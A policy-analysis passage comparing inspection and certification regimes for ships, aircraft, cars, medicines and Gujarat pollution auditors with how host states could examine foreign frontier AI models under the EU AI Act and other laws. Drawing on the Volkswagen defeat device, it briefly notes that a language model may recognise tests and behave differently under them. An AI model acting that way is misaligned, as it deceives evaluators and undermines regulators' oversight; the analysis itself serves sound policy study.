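Finding defects is useful only if it makes accidents rarer, and the evidence that it does is weaker than the number of inspections would suggest. *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections* (Knapp and Franses, 2007) combined 183,819 inspections from several regions with six years of accident records. It found a measurable effect of inspections on the chance of a very serious accident, but not on the chance of a serious or less serious one. Such studies have to account for the fact that inspectors choose ships that look risky, so ships with more inspections may also have more accidents, even if every inspection helps.

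Port authorities may be choosing the wrong ships to inspect. More than 70% of the ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not had an inspection in the same year, according to research reported by TradeWinds, a shipping newspaper. That figure needs some caution, because the pandemic cut inspections from 31,372 in 2019 to 19,416 in 2020 in the Tokyo MOU's region, and many uninspected ships had no accident. But a follow-up study found that better risk models could nearly halve the number of risky ships that inspectors miss. Sabine Knapp, who co-wrote the study, told the newspaper that port authorities give too much weight to a ship's flag and past detentions. Size, age and the owner's time in business were among the best predictors of serious incidents.

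Other research supports the usual methods. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (2008), which used 4,080 Swedish observations, found that a ship's flag was a significant predictor in its models of inspection intervals and defects. Nordic insurers found in 2018 that smaller ships with a detention in the previous three years were seven to nine times as likely to be total losses, TradeWinds reported. These findings can be reconciled with Knapp's. A ship's flag may predict the number of defects an inspector will find much better than it predicts whether the ship will sink. Detained ships may be at much higher risk but so few in number that most accidents happen to other ships. A host that ranks AI developers by the defects it finds could likewise be relying on a poor predictor of serious accidents.

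Shipowners also respond to inspections by moving their ships to other registers or regions. Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, studied 7,500 ships over six years and found that those in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag and classification society, especially if they had done so before. Their owners may have been escaping a bad rating, but worn-out ships also often change hands, and the new owners may register them elsewhere. Knapp added that stricter regions push some of the riskiest ships into the Indian Ocean. If so, part of the improvement in Europe's ports comes from displacing risky ships to other countries' ports.

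Some ships operate outside the system. The Paris MoU warns of substandard ships that pass along its members' coasts without calling at a port, where an inspector could board them. Others use a false flag, where the registration or the whole registry is fraudulent. *From Flags of Convenience to Flags of Deceit* explains that a falsely flagged ship is stateless, so any state may enforce its laws against it, but a state still has to stop the ship first. B would be in much the same position if its citizens used a model from a company with no office, customers or servers that B's courts could reach.

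Politics can also cut off the information that risk-based selection depends on. The Paris MoU suspended Russia in May 2022, but Russia is still a member of the Tokyo MOU, which keeps its database in Moscow. The link between the two groups' databases is now suspended.

### Aircraft

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, gives the home authority's certificate more weight. The state that registers an aircraft certifies it as airworthy, and other states must recognise the certificate if the requirements behind it are "equal to or above the minimum standards" of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Other states may search a foreign aircraft when it lands or departs and inspect its documents, but they may not require it to meet their own design rules.

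This duty covers visiting foreign aircraft. A European airline that buys an American aircraft registers it in Europe, so a European authority has to approve the design. Under an EU-US agreement, each side accepts much of the other's work on designs from the other's manufacturers. A host therefore gives its own formal approval but usually relies on the home authority for the evidence.

Because recognition depends on minimum standards, somebody has to check whether states enforce them. ICAO has audited its members' oversight systems since 1999, including their laws, inspector training and handling of safety problems. The United States also does its own assessments of foreign authorities, and the EU bans airlines from countries whose oversight it considers inadequate. These are working examples of jurisdictional certification. The penalties can be fairly mild. When the United States downgraded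 Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but could not add new ones. Mexico took more than two years to regain the higher rating.

None of these audits would have caught the problem with the Boeing 737 MAX. Its home authority was the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), one of the most experienced in the world. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor gave a false reading, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to pull it up. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died.

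The FAA had delegated much of the certification to a unit of Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. Delegation is normal in aviation, since no regulator can employ enough specialists to check every part of an airliner. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, and key people at the FAA did not fully understand the change. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in October 2019 that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the documents it submitted. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training requirements.

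After the first crash the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about fifteen more fatal accidents over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and relied on reminding pilots how to respond. After the second crash China grounded the aircraft within a day, and the EU and many other countries followed. On 12 March 2019 the FAA still saw no basis for grounding the aircraft, but it did so the next day, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

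The foreign authorities knew less about the aircraft than the FAA did, but they had the power to close their airspace, and two similar accidents in less than five months gave them enough reason to use it. But this way of finding a fault depended on two deadly crashes. The host authorities that had approved the design for their own airlines had not stopped it before the first crash because they had relied on the same American evidence, and a second check that draws on the first one's documents shares its blind spots.

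Europe then refused to let the FAA decide for it when the aircraft could return. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency insisted on approving the design changes itself, reviewed critical systems beyond MCAS, and ran its own test flights. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020, and the European agency followed ten weeks later. Its conditions were largely the same as the American ones, with a few differences, such as letting pilots silence a false stall warning that could distract them and temporarily banning certain high-precision landings. The main value of the separate review may have been to give European passengers and airlines an assurance that did not depend on an authority they no longer fully trusted.

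The 737 MAX aircraft that crashed matched their certificates, but the certified design had a fault. Of the three claims that a host takes on trust, the one about identity was true and the one about the soundness of the certificate was false. Even a perfect method of proving that each aircraft matched the certified design would not have revealed the fault.

### Cars

Volkswagen's diesel cars had the opposite problem. The tests were real and the cars passed them, but the cars behaved differently on the road.

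In the EU, a carmaker can choose which member state's authority to ask for approval of a new model, and the approval is valid in every member state. The carmaker also pays the technical service that conducts or witnesses the tests. Germany's authority approved many of the Volkswagen diesels, and authorities elsewhere approved others. The emissions test took place in a laboratory, where the car stood on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and drive length. It ran the pollution controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, most of them in Europe.

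By 2011, European researchers using portable equipment had measured high emissions from diesel cars on the road. The discovery of Volkswagen's cheat began with a study by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, which hoped to show that American diesels were cleaner than European ones because they faced stricter limits. It commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to drive three cars with measuring equipment on board. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed tests in the laboratory of California's air regulator.

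The researchers published these results in 2014, but the results did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that the excess emissions remained. The American regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the excess, and in September 2015 it admitted that it had cheated.

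Two parts of this sequence matter for AI. First, the investigators compared the same car's behaviour in two settings, one of which the software did not recognise as a test. Second, the regulators could withhold the next year's approval, which the company risked losing if it kept offering explanations. European researchers also had road measurements, but the authorities that had approved the cars didn't use them to force an answer.

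Physical goods controlled by software can therefore fail the condition that an item behaves the same under test as in use. Volkswagen's engineers had to program the deception deliberately, whereas a language model may come to recognise tests without anyone intending it. The car was also easier to check in one respect, because an instrument can measure exhaust emissions on any road and each regulator has a numerical limit to compare the reading with.

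The EU has since changed the tests and the incentives. New models must pass a test on the road with portable equipment. Since September 2020 each member state has had to check cars already on the market, with at least one test for every 40,000 new registrations. The European Commission can also test cars itself, order recalls and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. Carmakers may still choose their approval authority, but that authority's decision may no longer be final.

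### Medicines

Regulators must approve a medicine, and the factory that makes it must follow rules on matters such as hygiene, records and quality control. Regulators inspect factories abroad as well as at home, so for years American and European inspectors often visited the same plants. The EU and the United States now rely on each other's factory inspections, and their experience shows that such mutual recognition may take a lot of work to establish.

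The EU and the US first agreed to recognise each other's inspections of medicine manufacturers in 1998. They had three years to assess whether their inspection systems were equivalent, but they never finished, and the arrangement did not take effect for medicines. They started again in May 2014. The EU had to assess only the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and confirmed its capability in June 2017. The FDA had to assess the inspectorate of each EU member state, partly by observing audits of the inspectorates' work. It recognised the first eight in November 2017 and the last of the 28 in July 2019, five years after the second attempt began and more than twenty years after the first agreement.

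Both sides had decades of experience, similar rules and a strong interest in saving money. The first government institutes for testing frontier AI models opened in late 2023, so they have existed for less time than the FDA's assessment took. If A and B assessed each other in the same way before recognising each other's model tests, the assessment might take longer than a model stays on the market.

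The agreement is also narrower than the phrase "mutual recognition" suggests. Each side can still inspect a factory in the other's territory if it has a reason to, and the original scope excluded vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma. The two sides recognise each other's inspection reports, but the FDA and the European authorities still decide separately whether a medicine may be sold. B could do the same for AI by accepting A's test report on a model and deciding for itself whether B's hospitals should use the model. B would then not have to repeat the tests or adopt A's idea of acceptable risk.

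### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The records for ships, cars and aircraft all give reason to suspect that certifiers go easy on the firms that pay or employ them, but none isolates the cause. The best evidence comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how private auditors were hired and paid.

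Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The system had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI auditors. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years, no audit firm could keep the same client for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. These safeguards did not help much. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it cost to take the samples and analyse them properly, and some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

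The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly put about half into a new system and left the rest in the old one. Under the new system:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it;
- auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work with a small profit;
- engineering colleges went back unannounced and repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
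- in the second year, auditors whose readings matched these back-checks received more money.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some of the plants that had stayed in the old system. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported that 93% of the plants met the limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were over it. The auditors' figures clustered just under the limit, where a plant looks compliant without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

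The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, which would leave roughly one in twenty readings falsely compliant. Auditors still reported too many figures just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. These firms were therefore already competent enough, and the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the new system.

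Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations in the plants under the new system, compared with the others, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction. Duflo and colleagues think this is because plants expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. It helped that the regulator was willing to act, particularly against the worst offenders. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the sample. More honest audits might have achieved little if nobody had acted on them.

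The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The researchers argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher pay and report no more accurately. Back-checks alone would be a weak incentive if plants could still reward lenient auditors by rehiring them. Some evidence from outside the randomised comparison suggests that the accuracy bonus brought a further improvement. A government that copied only the easiest part, the central payment, could not count on an 80% reduction.

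### Applying these records to a few developers

The shipping lists work because there are thousands of ships. A flag gets a rating only after at least 30 inspections in three years, and a classification society only after 60, according to a press release from the Paris MoU (2026). A home state with two or three frontier developers may not certify 30 models in that time. Suppose hosts inspect $n$ of its certified models and find nothing wrong. If each inspection had a chance $q$ of finding a fault, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-q)^n$. The largest $q$ that would still give a clean record at least one time in twenty is

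$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Clean inspections in a row | Fault rate that could still lie behind them |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

After ten clean inspections, B still could not rule out that a quarter of A's certified models had faults that an inspection would find. The real evidence would be even weaker, because the calculation treats the models as independent, and successive models from one developer are not. B could gather evidence faster by counting smaller findings, such as undocumented changes or wrong entries in a test report. But the research on ships shows that the defects inspectors count most easily do not always predict disasters.

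Much of the difficulty in inspecting ships is choosing which of many thousands to board. A host that can inspect every frontier developer does not have that problem, so the findings about risk profiles are of little use for B. Flag-hopping is also less of a concern, though a developer could still move the company that signs the contracts to another jurisdiction.

The 737 MAX is a closer comparison to a deployed model than any ship. Two manufacturers dominate the market for large airliners, and every 737 MAX had the same software fault, just as every user of a model version depends on the same weights. The host states could ground the aircraft because they controlled their own airspace and their airlines had other planes to fly. A hospital system that had built its records and triage on one company's model might find a sudden suspension much harder to bear, and a health minister would know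 that before ordering one.

Some of the Gujarat reforms would work better than others with fewer auditors. In the first year 42 audit firms worked on the plants, so random assignment could separate a plant from the auditor it would have chosen. If only three firms were competent to test frontier models, a developer could be friendly with all three. Central payment and back-checks do not depend on the number of firms, but a back-check needs a second measurement of the same thing. The colleges in Gujarat took their samples at the same outlets as the auditors, usually soon after them, and compared both readings with a fixed limit. A second examiner of a model would need the same version, deployed configuration and depth of access as the first, and the two would have to agree beforehand on what counts as useful help with a biological weapon.

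## Legal texts: what each state may demand of a developer

International law limits how far a host state can compel a developer to give its examiners the access that the home state's examiners had. The best-known statement of that limit is the 1927 *Lotus* judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. The court held that no state may exercise its power on another state's territory unless a treaty or custom permits it. It also held that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to events outside their territory, and so it sided with Turkey, which had prosecuted a French officer over France's objection. The officer had been on watch when a French steamer sank a Turkish ship on the high seas.

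State B may make rules for a developer in state A because the developer sells to people in B. B's inspectors may not enter the developer's offices in A or its data centre in state C without those states' consent. Remote access is a harder case. If an official in B logs in to a machine in C with a password from the developer, she has not broken into it. C might still object that the developer gave her the password only because B threatened to fine it.

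The host's usual leverage is access to its market. The FDA, for example, can't force its way into a factory in another country, but since 2012 American law has treated a medicine as adulterated if the factory's owner refuses or delays an inspection, and the FDA can stop adulterated medicines at the border. The owner can keep the inspectors out if it is willing to give up its American customers. A host can offer an AI developer the same choice, but the threat is weaker when the host's market is worth less to the developer.

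### The European Union's powers over general-purpose models

The EU AI Act is the most developed use of this lever for AI. The Act, archived in AGORA as *EU AI Act* (2024), covers every company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. This includes companies that supply a free model as part of a commercial activity. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for these models through its AI Office, while national authorities handle most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. All developers of general-purpose models must keep certain documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, must also address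 dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

*Article 54*, as reproduced by RGPD, requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint a representative established in the EU before selling a model there. The AI Office can address the representative instead of the developer. The representative must end the arrangement if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model carries systemic risk.

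The representative gives the Commission a point of contact but little that it could seize. The representative holds documents rather than model weights, and the article on fines applies to providers, the Act's term for the companies that supply models. A developer could meet the requirement by hiring a small firm in Dublin and keeping all its own staff, machines and money elsewhere.

The Commission publishes the current text of the Act article by article. Its remaining powers are listed here roughly from least to most intrusive. Under Article 91, it can request the documentation a developer must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the possible fines for a wrong or misleading answer. A developer may let its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible for what they write.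 The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before sending a request. The Commission has already begun to use its Article 91 powers.

Article 92 lets the AI Office examine the model itself after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can do so if the documents were not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The first case resembles port state control, where an inspector reads a ship's certificates before looking further. In the second, the AI Office does not first have to find fault with the documents, so it has more freedom than a port inspector, who needs "clear grounds" to go beyond the certificates.

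### What access to the model includes

Article 92 refers to access through an API, the interface that other software uses to send inputs to a model and receive its outputs, and to "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) fills in the details. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

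Under the regulation, the Commission may ask for:

- the model's weights and source code;
- internal access, up to and beyond what the developer's own employees have;
- access to the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while it is answering.

These powers go far beyond black-box access and cover the weights and much of the deployed configuration. In principle, the Commission could compare the filters and system instructions on the developer's servers with those in the developer's documentation. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission would have to justify asking for weights if querying the model through an API could be enough.

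Two smaller provisions deal with ways a developer could obstruct an inspection. The Commission can set minimum speeds and volumes for access, because a developer might otherwise provide a connection so slow that thousands of test questions would take months. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the inspectors do. This keeps the test questions from the developer, but the developer still knows an inspection is taking place because it has just opened the account. The model could also still recognise a test from the questions.

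The regulation gives the Commission no express power to enter a building, and it doesn't specify where the Commission should examine a model's weights. The Commission could do so on the developer's own servers, which would reduce the risk of theft, or it could ask for a copy. Either way the developer has to cooperate, and if its data centre is outside the EU, EU officials can't start the machines themselves.

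The home state can also prevent that cooperation. A's export law might forbid the developer to show its weights to foreigners, so the developer would have to break one state's law or the other's. This concern is realistic, since in June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to block access to two of its models for anyone who was not a US citizen. The EU regulation has no procedure for such a conflict.

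The Commission's power to inspect a model before its release is less certain. Stan reported that it has this power, but the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for such work. A developer could argue that the Commission has no authority over a model until it reaches the market, though the Commission might answer that some duties begin earlier.

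### Who inspects for the Commission

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list based on such a call, through ordinary procurement, or directly from the Act's scientific panel. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI companies in at least the previous twelve months. It must also check experts' information security before appointing them.

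These are factors to consider, so a recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban might have left the Commission with few candidates, because organisations with experience testing frontier models mostly gained it by working with the developers. The developer can object to an expert, and the Commission may end an appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert lacks the required qualities. This high standard of proof should stop developers from using objections to delay an inspection. It could also leave an expert with a real conflict of interest in place if the evidence is strong but does not meet the standard.

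The Commission chooses these experts. Developers also hire outside evaluators, and the AI Office has been working on who should qualify. The code of practice, which developers can sign to show compliance, requires them to use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the developer searches and finds nobody suitable. On 15 July 2026 the AI Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations, and in October it published a report on the discussion, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The AI Office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. They should know both the subject, such as biology or cybersecurity, and how to test models, and the developer should have no managerial, financial or operational influence over them.

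Participants asked for clearer criteria for financial and managerial independence, and the AI Office says its views may change. Financial independence will probably be the hardest to achieve, because a developer that chooses and pays its evaluator has the same influence over it as the plants in Gujarat had over their auditors. A score could exclude an evaluator that belongs to the developer, but even an honest firm would still want to be hired again.

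### Restricting a model and fining its developer

If an inspection finds a problem, or the developer won't allow one, the Commission can use Article 93 to tell the developer to comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. It can tell the developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The other measures don't require an evaluation but must be "necessary and appropriate", so the Commission could argue that a developer's refusal to let anyone examine a model is reason enough to restrict it. If the developer offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

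A developer can recall a closed model in an afternoon, mostly by cutting off its EU users. Open-weight models are much harder to recall because copies people have already downloaded will keep working.

The implementing regulation adds a faster route. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. But it must first find, at least on initial evidence, that the developer has broken the Act. Aviation authorities, by contrast, grounded the 737 MAX before anyone had established who had broken which rule. If a model proved dangerous even though its developer had apparently followed the Act, the Commission would have to use Article 93 instead.

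Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, withholds information or gives false answers, ignores a measure under Article 93, or refuses access to the model. The fine can be up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The deterrence formula from the theory of inspections gives an idea of how much these fines can do. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. Suppose it could gain €200 million by secretly dropping a safeguard, and an inspection would detect this half the time. The chance of an inspection would then have to exceed

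$$\frac{200}{0.5 \times 600} \approx 67\%$$

for the fine alone to deter it. With a turnover of €5 billion, the maximum fine is €150 million, and no inspection rate would be enough. The possible loss of EU sales makes the threat stronger, so the power to restrict a model may matter more than the fine.

Refusing access carries the same maximum fine as breaking the Act. A developer that knows an inspection would reveal a serious breach might therefore prefer to refuse and pay the fine. The Commission can respond by basing the fine on the gravity and duration of the refusal, or by restricting the model.

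Fining a developer also takes time. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can see the evidence, but only its outside lawyers and experts may read documents that contain other companies' secrets. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, or longer if there is a court case. By then the model will probably have been replaced several times. Fines can punish a developer and warn others, but they are too slow to protect people using a dangerous model today.

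Collecting a fine from a company with nothing in the EU can be harder still. Several European data protection authorities have fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from online photographs. France fined it €20 million in 2022 and added €5.2 million the next year for not complying. When the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024, the company replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the decision was unlawful. Frontier developers have far more to lose, since they have offices, customers and contracts in Europe, but one that withdrew from the market altogether could respond as Clearview did.

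Some critics doubt that the EU will use its powers fully. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes the view of Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile and thinks states without such developers should focus on how people use AI.

The same paper describes a disagreement over whether EU rules help other host states. Some argue that developers can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full documentation, because extra paperwork costs little compared with training a model. Others argue that the EU's code of practice calls for safety measures in the model itself, and that building a separate version for each market would cost too much. If the second view is right, B's hospitals get some of the benefit of the EU's rules even if B does nothing. B still wouldn't get the inspection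 reports, which the Commission has to keep confidential if they contain business secrets.

### No certificate for a foreign authority to issue

The EU does not require a third party to certify a general-purpose model before its sale. The developer assesses its own model, and the Commission can check afterwards. The AI Act defines "conformity assessment", the legal term for checking a product against requirements, only for high-risk AI systems, which are systems for particular sensitive uses such as some medical and employment decisions. CSIS, a Washington research organisation, confirms in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the Act does not mandate third-party evaluations of models.

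*Article 39* of the Act allows an assessment body in another country to assess high-risk systems in place of an EU-approved one, provided it meets the Act's requirements and its country has an agreement with the EU. *Recital 127* encourages the Commission to negotiate such agreements, in line with the EU's commitments under the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, but a recital explains a law's purpose and creates no duty by itself. Because Article 39 covers only assessments of high-risk systems, these passages don't show that foreign certificates for frontier models are on the way.

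For example, an American laboratory might one day assess a recruitment system for the European market under such an agreement. It could not issue an EU certificate for the frontier model inside the system, because no such certificate exists. Mutual recognition between the EU and the home state of a frontier developer would therefore need new EU rules as well as an agreement. The EU has also postponed most of its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028.

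### What the United States asks of its own developers

The United States could demand far more than any host, because its law governs most of the leading developers and their staff. But the federal government has mostly asked for cooperation. CSIS describes a brief change of direction in spring 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, head of the National Economic Council, said the government was considering an order that would allow the release of future models with security implications only after they had "been proven safe". The executive order of 2 June 2026 instead set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to models before release.

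The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, has separate agreements for pre-release tests with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements can give examiners time with a model before its release, which the EU AI Act may not. But they give the government less control over the outcome. If a model does badly, CAISI can warn the company and other parts of the government, but the company can still release the model without breaking any testing rule. A host that relied on CAISI's tests would also depend on the companies' willingness to continue them.

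In September 2026 the White House and several technology companies signed an accord on controlling advanced AI. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts it with the EU's fines, because the accord has no legal force. The companies have since agreed on dates. After a meeting on 3 December, as CNA reported, the White House said that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each:

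- form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026;
- announce by the same day a process for controls to ensure that models do not access computer systems in unexpected ways;
- have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027;
- aim to have an independent committee of the board review compliance by that date.

An external auditor with access to a company's staff and systems could learn much more than a foreign official with only a user account. But each company hires its own auditor, and the published milestones do not specify how independent the auditor must be or who will see its findings. If only the board sees them, B cannot use them as a certificate. B could make the auditor's report a condition of its hospitals' contracts, and the developer could then decide whether the sale was worth disclosing it.

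The American states have gone further, but their laws differ on audits. Illinois SB 315, newly approved when CSIS compared the laws in mid-2026, requires independent audits of frontier developers. The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a similar requirement, but legislators removed it after fierce opposition. California's SB 53 gained an audit requirement in July 2025 but lost it before the final text. The final New York and California laws require developers only to disclose whether they use outside evaluators.

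Another California bill, AB 1405, deals with AI auditors. As introduced by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan in 2025, it would have required them to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Enrolment would help a foreign authority identify an auditor and check for complaints, but it would not require developers to hire one.

Illinois has the strictest rule, although the leading American developers have their headquarters elsewhere, mostly in California. Within the United States, it is therefore more like a host state than a home state. Its law may also be vulnerable to federal action. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a federal law that would override many of them. Such a law could end the compulsory audit before any foreign government had relied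 on an audit report.

The audits would also differ in what they cover. The American state laws that CSIS compared concentrate on catastrophes, defined by thresholds such as 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. EU law also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. A sound American audit might resolve the EU's questions about biological weapons without covering manipulation at all. An American or EU audit might also reveal little about B's main concern, which is whether the model gives patients bad advice in their own language.

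### Britain, China and South Korea

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced government testing bodies, but no law lets it demand a model, so it relies on developers to let it test theirs. Developers may be more open with examiners who can't punish them, and the institute can agree on new kinds of test without waiting for legislation. But it can't keep a model off the British market. In the twenty jurisdictions covered by *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, almost every evaluation body also lacked the power to act on its findings.

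China checks generative AI services before they launch. Since August 2023, its rules have required a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service offered to the public that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots. Officials can ask about the training data and the algorithm, and the company must give them the technical support they need.

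A technical document from 2024, which later became the basis for a national standard, describes the tests. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. These figures are unusually precise, and another examiner could repeat the test. But the first category of risk the document lists is content that violates "core socialist values", so a pass is better evidence about political censorship than about whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

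The Chinese rules apply to services for the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer that offers a model only to people abroad does not need to file it, so other host states can't assume that every Chinese model has passed these tests. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have it blocked. Blocking works against a company with no Chinese office, but it requires more control over the network than many governments have or want.

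South Korea's approach is closer to the EU's. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires developers of models above a computation threshold to identify and reduce risks and report the results to the science ministry. A foreign company with no Korean address must appoint a domestic representative if it meets a size threshold, such as a million daily users in the country. The law holds the company responsible if the representative breaks the rules in carrying out its duties. The ministry can demand documents, inspect business premises in Korea and order the company to correct a violation.

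The Korean law's weakness is its penalty, which is negligible for a frontier developer. A company that fails to appoint a representative or ignores an order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period before it would impose any fines. A frontier developer will probably comply anyway, because Korean ministries and large companies are valuable customers and a public dispute would hurt it more than the fine. B could easily copy the law, but would gain less from it if its market were much smaller than Korea's.

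### What trade agreements allow

A host that inspects foreign models must also follow its trade agreements. The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* encourages states to accept foreign results and also limits how they may check products. A state must treat foreign products no worse than similar domestic ones, ask only for the information it needs to assess them, and protect foreign companies' confidential information as well as that of domestic companies. For example, state B could not demand training methods from state A's developer while asking its own developer only for a two-page summary.

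However, that agreement covers goods, and a closed model on a server in C looks more like a service. The WTO's agreement on services is less strict about certificates. It lets a state recognise another's standards or licences, but the state must give other countries an adequate opportunity to negotiate something comparable. If B accepted A's certificates under an agreement, it would have to give D and E that opportunity, but it would not have to accept certificates from a country with weaker tests.

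Some newer trade agreements limit governments' access to source code. Under the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020, none of the three may demand a company's source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for selling software on its territory. The rule is meant to stop governments from demanding technology in exchange for market access. Regulators and courts may still require a company to hand over source code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, provided they protect it from unauthorised disclosure.

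This exception favours inspection over certification. An American developer could object under the agreement if Canada required every AI developer to submit its source code before selling a model, but Canadian regulators could ask for the code of a single model they were investigating because of a particular concern. The trade agreement between the EU and Britain has a similar ban, but its general exceptions can explicitly apply to a certification procedure, so a government there might also be able to defend a routine demand for source code.

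The clauses may not protect weights. Programmers don't write weights the way they write source code, and the EU's implementing regulation lists the two separately. A government that wanted to examine a model's weights could argue that the clauses don't mention them. A developer could reply that weights are the modern equivalent of the secrets the clauses were meant to protect.

These clauses have also lost some support. In October 2023 the United States stopped backing a ban on government demands for source code in the WTO's digital trade talks, to give Congress room to regulate technology companies. The 2024 text from those talks did not include such a ban. For now, developers' main legal protections against an intrusive host state are the host's own laws, such as the EU's rules on proportionate access and confidentiality, and their home state's restrictions on what they may hand over.

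The table compares the main powers. "Local office" means an office in the state or union that has the power.

| Power | Trigger | Sanction | Does it reach a developer with no local office? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: request for documents and information | The Commission needs them to assess compliance | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, through its EU representative, though a fine may be hard to collect |
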